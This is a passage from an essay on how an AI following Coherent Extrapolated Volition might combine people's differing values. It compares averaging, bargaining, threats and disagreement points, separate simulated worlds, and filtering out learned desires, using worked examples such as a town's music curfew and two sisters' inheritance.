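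Averaging also assumes that the group can rank every pair of options. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that an AI making high-stakes decisions should not assume this. Philosophers have found sets of attractive principles about the good of a population that contradict one another. One principle implies that A is better than B, another that B is better than C, and a third that C is better than A. Eckersley proposes that the AI leave some of these comparisons undecided. He proves that it must leave at least two undecided, because deciding any two would settle the third. For example, if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A must be better than C. When a comparison is undecided, the AI could ask people what to do or look for another option, much as CEV leaves options open where people disagree.

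### Bargaining

An average ignores the possibility that people care about different parts of a decision. In *Moral Trade*, Ord compares people with different moral views to two children who each prefer the other's packed lunch. If they swap, both are better off. In Forethought's example, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob about litter. Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both think the world has improved.

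Values left over from people's individual learning can make such deals easier. Suppose that Anna and Clara inherit the river and a cinema, and each sister divides 10 points of value between the two.

| What the sisters want | Anna's values | Clara's values | Best equal deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each loves a different thing | River 9, cinema 1 | River 1, cinema 9 | Each gets 9 |
| Neither has a favourite | River 5, cinema 5 | River 5, cinema 5 | Each gets 5 |
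| Both love the river | River 9, cinema 1 | River 9, cinema 1 | Each expects 5 from a coin toss |

The sisters do better when their histories have made them love different things than when their desires are identical, whether both are indifferent or both love the river.

Forethought describes a related effect, the "narcissism of small differences". Suppose Annie and Bob both care most about worship but worship different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie's and Bob's values are more similar to each other's than to Claudia's, yet either of them could probably gain more from a deal with Claudia, because no single act of worship would satisfy both Annie and Bob. By contrast, people who care about bliss and people who care about wisdom might create a society that is both very blissful and very wise. Forethought calls something that serves two sets of values at once a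 "hybrid good".

Different tastes can also make up for scarcity. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Sarma, 2017) gives the example of two people who both want the only apple. If one of them had learned to prefer pears, that person would be satisfied with a pear instead.

Bargaining could also give Anna more influence than CEV's rules about coherence would. Arbital discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "parliamentary model", in which delegates for different views negotiate, and each can use its limited influence on the decisions it cares about most. Bostrom designed it for a person who is unsure which moral theory is right, but it could also represent different people. Arbital's example is a small minority who strongly oppose harming animals. If most other people would gain little from doing so, the minority should be able to prevent it.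 Similarly, Anna could use all her influence on one river. If the company could build its dam almost as cheaply in another valley, even a very small share of influence might be enough.

Bargaining can also be better than fighting. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines two groups racing to build the first AI that could impose its maker's values on the world. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are. Animal welfarists want to remove the suffering in them, even if that means removing most of the habitats. Each group values complete victory at 100 and defeat at 0 and has a 50% chance of winning, so the race has an expected value of 50 for each.

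The groups could instead agree to remove about 60% of the suffering animals while keeping some of every species. They would start with the animals the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. Each group might value this deal at about 60. It works because the ecologists care more about variety and large, majestic animals than about the number of termites.

Such deals are not necessarily fair. Tomasik argues that people who could win a fight have no reason to accept much less than they expect to gain by fighting, so those with more power get more of what they want. CEV is meant to avoid this by counting everyone equally. A reader of the Arbital article objects that equal counting would greatly reduce the influence of many currently powerful people, including researchers, investors and regulators, and that this might start a conflict instead of preventing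 one. If starting positions reflect power, the learned desires of the rich and well armed will count for much more than other people's.

Some people would also refuse to compromise. Tomasik describes an agent that thinks the value of a happy brain increases with the square of its size. If M is all the matter available, a 50% chance of getting everything is worth ½M² to this agent, while half the matter for certain is worth only (½M)² = ¼M², so it would prefer to gamble. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare. More commonly, people hold some values sacred, and offering them money to give these up can make them less willing to compromise. They may still trade one sacred value for another. Anna might be offended by a cheque for her river but agree to the dam if it saved her grandmother's village from flooding.

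### Threats and the cost of failing to agree

Unfortunately, the differences that let people trade with little sacrifice also let them make threats with little sacrifice. In an example from Forethought, Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice can threaten to mistreat animals unless Bob gives her what she wants. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world would have been better without her. If Alice cared about animals too, she would lose something by carrying out the threat. Similarly, Clara doesn't care about the river, so she could let Anna keep it and give up almost nothing, but she could just as easily threaten to destroy it. The more particular attachments someone has, the more things other people can threaten.

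Much therefore depends on what happens if people fail to agree. In Bostrom's original proposal, according to Arbital, the negotiators compare any deal with a lottery in which each has a chance of becoming dictator. Thomas Cederborg pointed out that this lottery gives enormous power to anyone who sincerely wants to ruin the future for others.

Suppose that 99% of people want the same good future, which they value at 1. They value getting nothing at 0 and hell at −100. The other 1% want to create hell for everyone but themselves. If the talks fail, the 99% can expect:

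0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

This is worse than nothing, so the 99% would give up the entire good future in return for a promise not to create hell. The 1% would not be making a threat in the usual sense, because they actually want hell. If the 99% valued hell at −50 instead, the lottery would be worth 0.49 to them, and they could still lose about half the value of the future in the negotiations.

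In a note added to the Arbital article in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted Cederborg's argument as more than enough reason not to use this lottery as the starting point. The problem is serious for learned desires like the zealot's, because far more than 1% of people could be taught them, though many of those people might change their minds on reflection.

Other starting points avoid the lottery but have other problems. If everyone keeps what they have now until they reach a deal, nobody gains influence by wanting to create hell. But people who benefit from present injustices can then demand something in return for ending them. A majority vote protects most people from a cruel minority, but as Forethought notes, a majority can also ban things that a minority values highly, even if the majority cares little about them. The townspeople could vote to dam Anna's river for a small saving on their electricity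 bills.

### Giving each person a separate world

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Personal Universes*, proposes to avoid combining people's values, because he thinks their moral preferences probably can't be merged without sacrificing someone's interests. Each person would instead live in a simulated universe that an AI continually adapts to that person's values. The simulation would be indistinguishable from reality, and the other people in it could be characters without consciousness.

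This method would suit many learned leftovers very well. In the town example, each resident could have music that stopped at exactly the right time, and the expected loss would fall from almost 4 to 0. Yampolskiy adds that people could undo actions they regretted, and that if one universe's AI failed, the damage would stay inside that universe. He claims the arrangement is strictly better for everyone except those who want other people's values to go unsatisfied.

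That exception covers too few people. Anna doesn't want other people to be unhappy, but she wants the river itself left alone, and a perfect copy would not satisfy her. Yampolskiy suggests that people should probably forget that they are in a simulation. Forgetting might stop Anna from feeling sad, but if the real river were dammed, she still would not have got what she wanted. Ines, who wants everyone to live in close communities, and many altruists also have desires that no private universe could satisfy. The same reader of the Arbital article observes that people often have preferences about what happens in the world as a whole, and that these compete for resources because satisfying any of them uses some up.

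People who love each other will also want to live together. Yampolskiy would let two or more people share a universe if they accepted a common set of values, with an option to divorce. He concedes that a shared universe would match each person's own values less closely. A mother and her adult son who want to see each other every day would have to agree on where to live and how to spend their evenings. For people who want to live with family, friends and neighbours, separate universes would reduce the number of values that have to fit together but would not remove the problem.

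It also matters who else is in a private universe. Yampolskiy would let a person be a tyrant in one, and if the subjects are not conscious, this harms no one. But Yudkowsky worried that selfish people might vote for a rule letting anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them. The rule would hurt none of the voters, so only people who cared about the victims would object. Enforcing a ban on cruelty in every universe would require at least one collective decision.

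Yudkowsky thought separate worlds might be a good final arrangement but a bad starting point. If an AI begins by combining everyone's volitions, people can choose to be separated later. But a design that begins with separate individuals gives humanity as a whole no way to change the rules between them, so the programmers would have to get those rules right on the first attempt. They would need to define an individual, for example, and decide what to do with babies. Nothing in a six-month-old's mind specifies that it should grow into an adult human, so an AI that served only the baby's own volition might turn it into something its parents would not recognise as their child.

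### Removing learned desires first

All these methods would reach agreement more easily if the AI removed learned leftovers before combining people's volitions. In the town, the imagined versions of the residents would then all want the music to stop at 11 pm. But unless the AI also changed the real residents, they would still have all the desires they had learned, and they would have to live with the result.

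The table compares what the real residents would lose under different arrangements. It uses the same two cultural groups and assumes that personal shifts within each group still have a standard deviation of 2 hours. Each figure is therefore the squared distance from the group's average ideal, plus 4. In the last row, each person has a private supply of music.

| When the music stops | Average loss, late-evening group | Average loss, early risers | Average loss, whole town |
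|---|---|---|---|
| 5 am, because nobody can agree on a rule | 13 | 53 | 29 |
| 11 pm, after removing learned desires | 13 | 5 | 9.8 |
| 12.24 am, the average with learned desires kept | 6.6 | 9.8 | 7.8 |
| 2 am and 10 pm, in separate squares | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Each person's own ideal time | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best argument for removing learned desires is that the result is much better for the town than a deadlock in which the music plays until 5 am. If a method acts only on agreement, and disagreement leaves something terrible in place, people may prefer an answer that ignores much of what they love to no answer at all. But averaging would also have ended the deadlock and left the town better off than removing learned desires would, and separate squares would have been better still.

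When differences are purely personal, removing them hardly changes the average, as the earlier calculation showed. Removing them changes the decision only when many people have learned the same thing, and then some groups gain at the expense of others. Here the early risers lose 5 if the town ignores learned desires and 9.8 if it averages them, so they have a selfish reason to argue that only inborn desires should count. The late-evening group has a selfish reason to argue the opposite.

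In real life, removing learned desires would take away much of what makes people's lives their own. An AI that served only Anna's inborn desires would have reason to give her beautiful places, affection and respect, but no reason to save this river. It might also serve some people badly in ordinary ways. Arbital gives an example of unhelpful behavior in which a vegetarian is offered pepperoni pizza because it would taste best to them. Removing learned desires would lead to the same mistake if the vegetarian had learned their principles and inherited their taste for meat.

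A filter based on where desires came from would not reliably remove the desires that cause the most trouble, either. It would remove Anna's love of the river, which harms hardly anyone, but keep the wish to outrank other people, which may be inborn and sets nearly everyone against everyone else. It would also remove much of what lets people compete for different things, such as one architect's learned wish to be admired by anglers.

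Yudkowsky considered something close to removal, but only as a fallback. If extrapolating real people gave a terrible result, the programmers might instead extrapolate an "idealized generic human", perhaps with an initial push towards altruism. He thought they should get no more than about three attempts, because anyone who kept trying definitions until one gave an answer they liked would be choosing the future for everybody else.

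### Who decides what to remove

Before an AI could remove learned desires, someone would have to decide which desires are learned. The earlier discussion of universal mechanisms suggests that many can't be clearly classified. A mother's love for her son, for example, depends on both inborn machinery and years of caring for him. Programmers who classified it as learned rather than inborn would discard one of the strongest desires people have. A neuroscientist could describe how the love developed and still be unable to say which label should determine whether the AI keeps it.

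The programmers would also bring their own learned values to the task. Yudkowsky discusses a proposal to extrapolate people's compassion and leave out their hatred. He points out that the programmers got the idea that compassion is good and hatred is bad from their own minds, so he would rather extrapolate everyone's ability to make such judgements than build in the judgements of a few people. The same reply applies to a rule that only inborn desires count, since nobody is born believing that rule.

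Some proposals filter values by their content, regardless of their origin. Arbital describes one for the case where most people turn out to be content to enslave or hurt artificial beings. The AI would first extrapolate everyone's volition, and the extrapolated volitions of the project's contributors would accept or reject the result. If they rejected it, the AI would start again, leaving out any part of a person that would ignore everyone else's wishes if it had the power. Someone who thinks it is acceptable to act without regard for others has little reason to complain about being left out. This filter would remove Dennis's ambition to own the world but keep Anna's love of the river. It might also keep the zealot's values, if he sincerely believed he was acting for the good of the people he wanted to punish.

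Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, propose a different filter for present-day AI systems. They argue that AI should be competent, accurate, honest and lawful even where most people would prefer otherwise, and should adapt to people's values only within those limits. They point out that some widely held values are harmful, such as the belief, held by roughly 30% of adults worldwide, that raising a child properly requires physical punishment. Kazeev and Phan would let an AI accommodate both sides of a disagreement if no external benchmark shows which side is right and serving either side stays within the four limits. Individualism and collectivism both pass this test, and Anna's love of the river presumably would too.

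This is a better way to choose what to exclude than asking what people learned, because it doesn't penalise harmless attachments. But it would settle few disagreements about what people want for its own sake. Evidence about child development can count against physical punishment because nearly everyone who hits their children wants them to do well. If the zealot has given up his false beliefs and still wants sinners to suffer, no measurement will show that he is mistaken. Kazeev and Phan object to CEV because it would, in principle, permit anything that idealised people wanted. Their requirements of honesty and lawfulness would rule out some of those things, but ruling out the zealot's wish would require a further moral judgement.

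People could also decide for themselves which of their desires an AI should ignore. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier et al., 2026) distinguishes guidance that people consent to from goals that others define or enforce on their behalf. The paper is about AI systems that help people flourish, and it favours many legitimate centres of oversight over a single authority. CEV already gives people this kind of choice. Anna could ask the AI to ignore her love of the river when it makes rules for the whole world, but to consider it when someone proposes a dam in her valley.

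Consent would work well for people like Anna, who could give up a little influence over other people's lives without giving up the river. It would not work for those who most want to control others, because they would be the least willing to have their desires ignored. Even if an AI let each person decide about their own harmless attachments, it could still need a collective rule against cruelty and domination.
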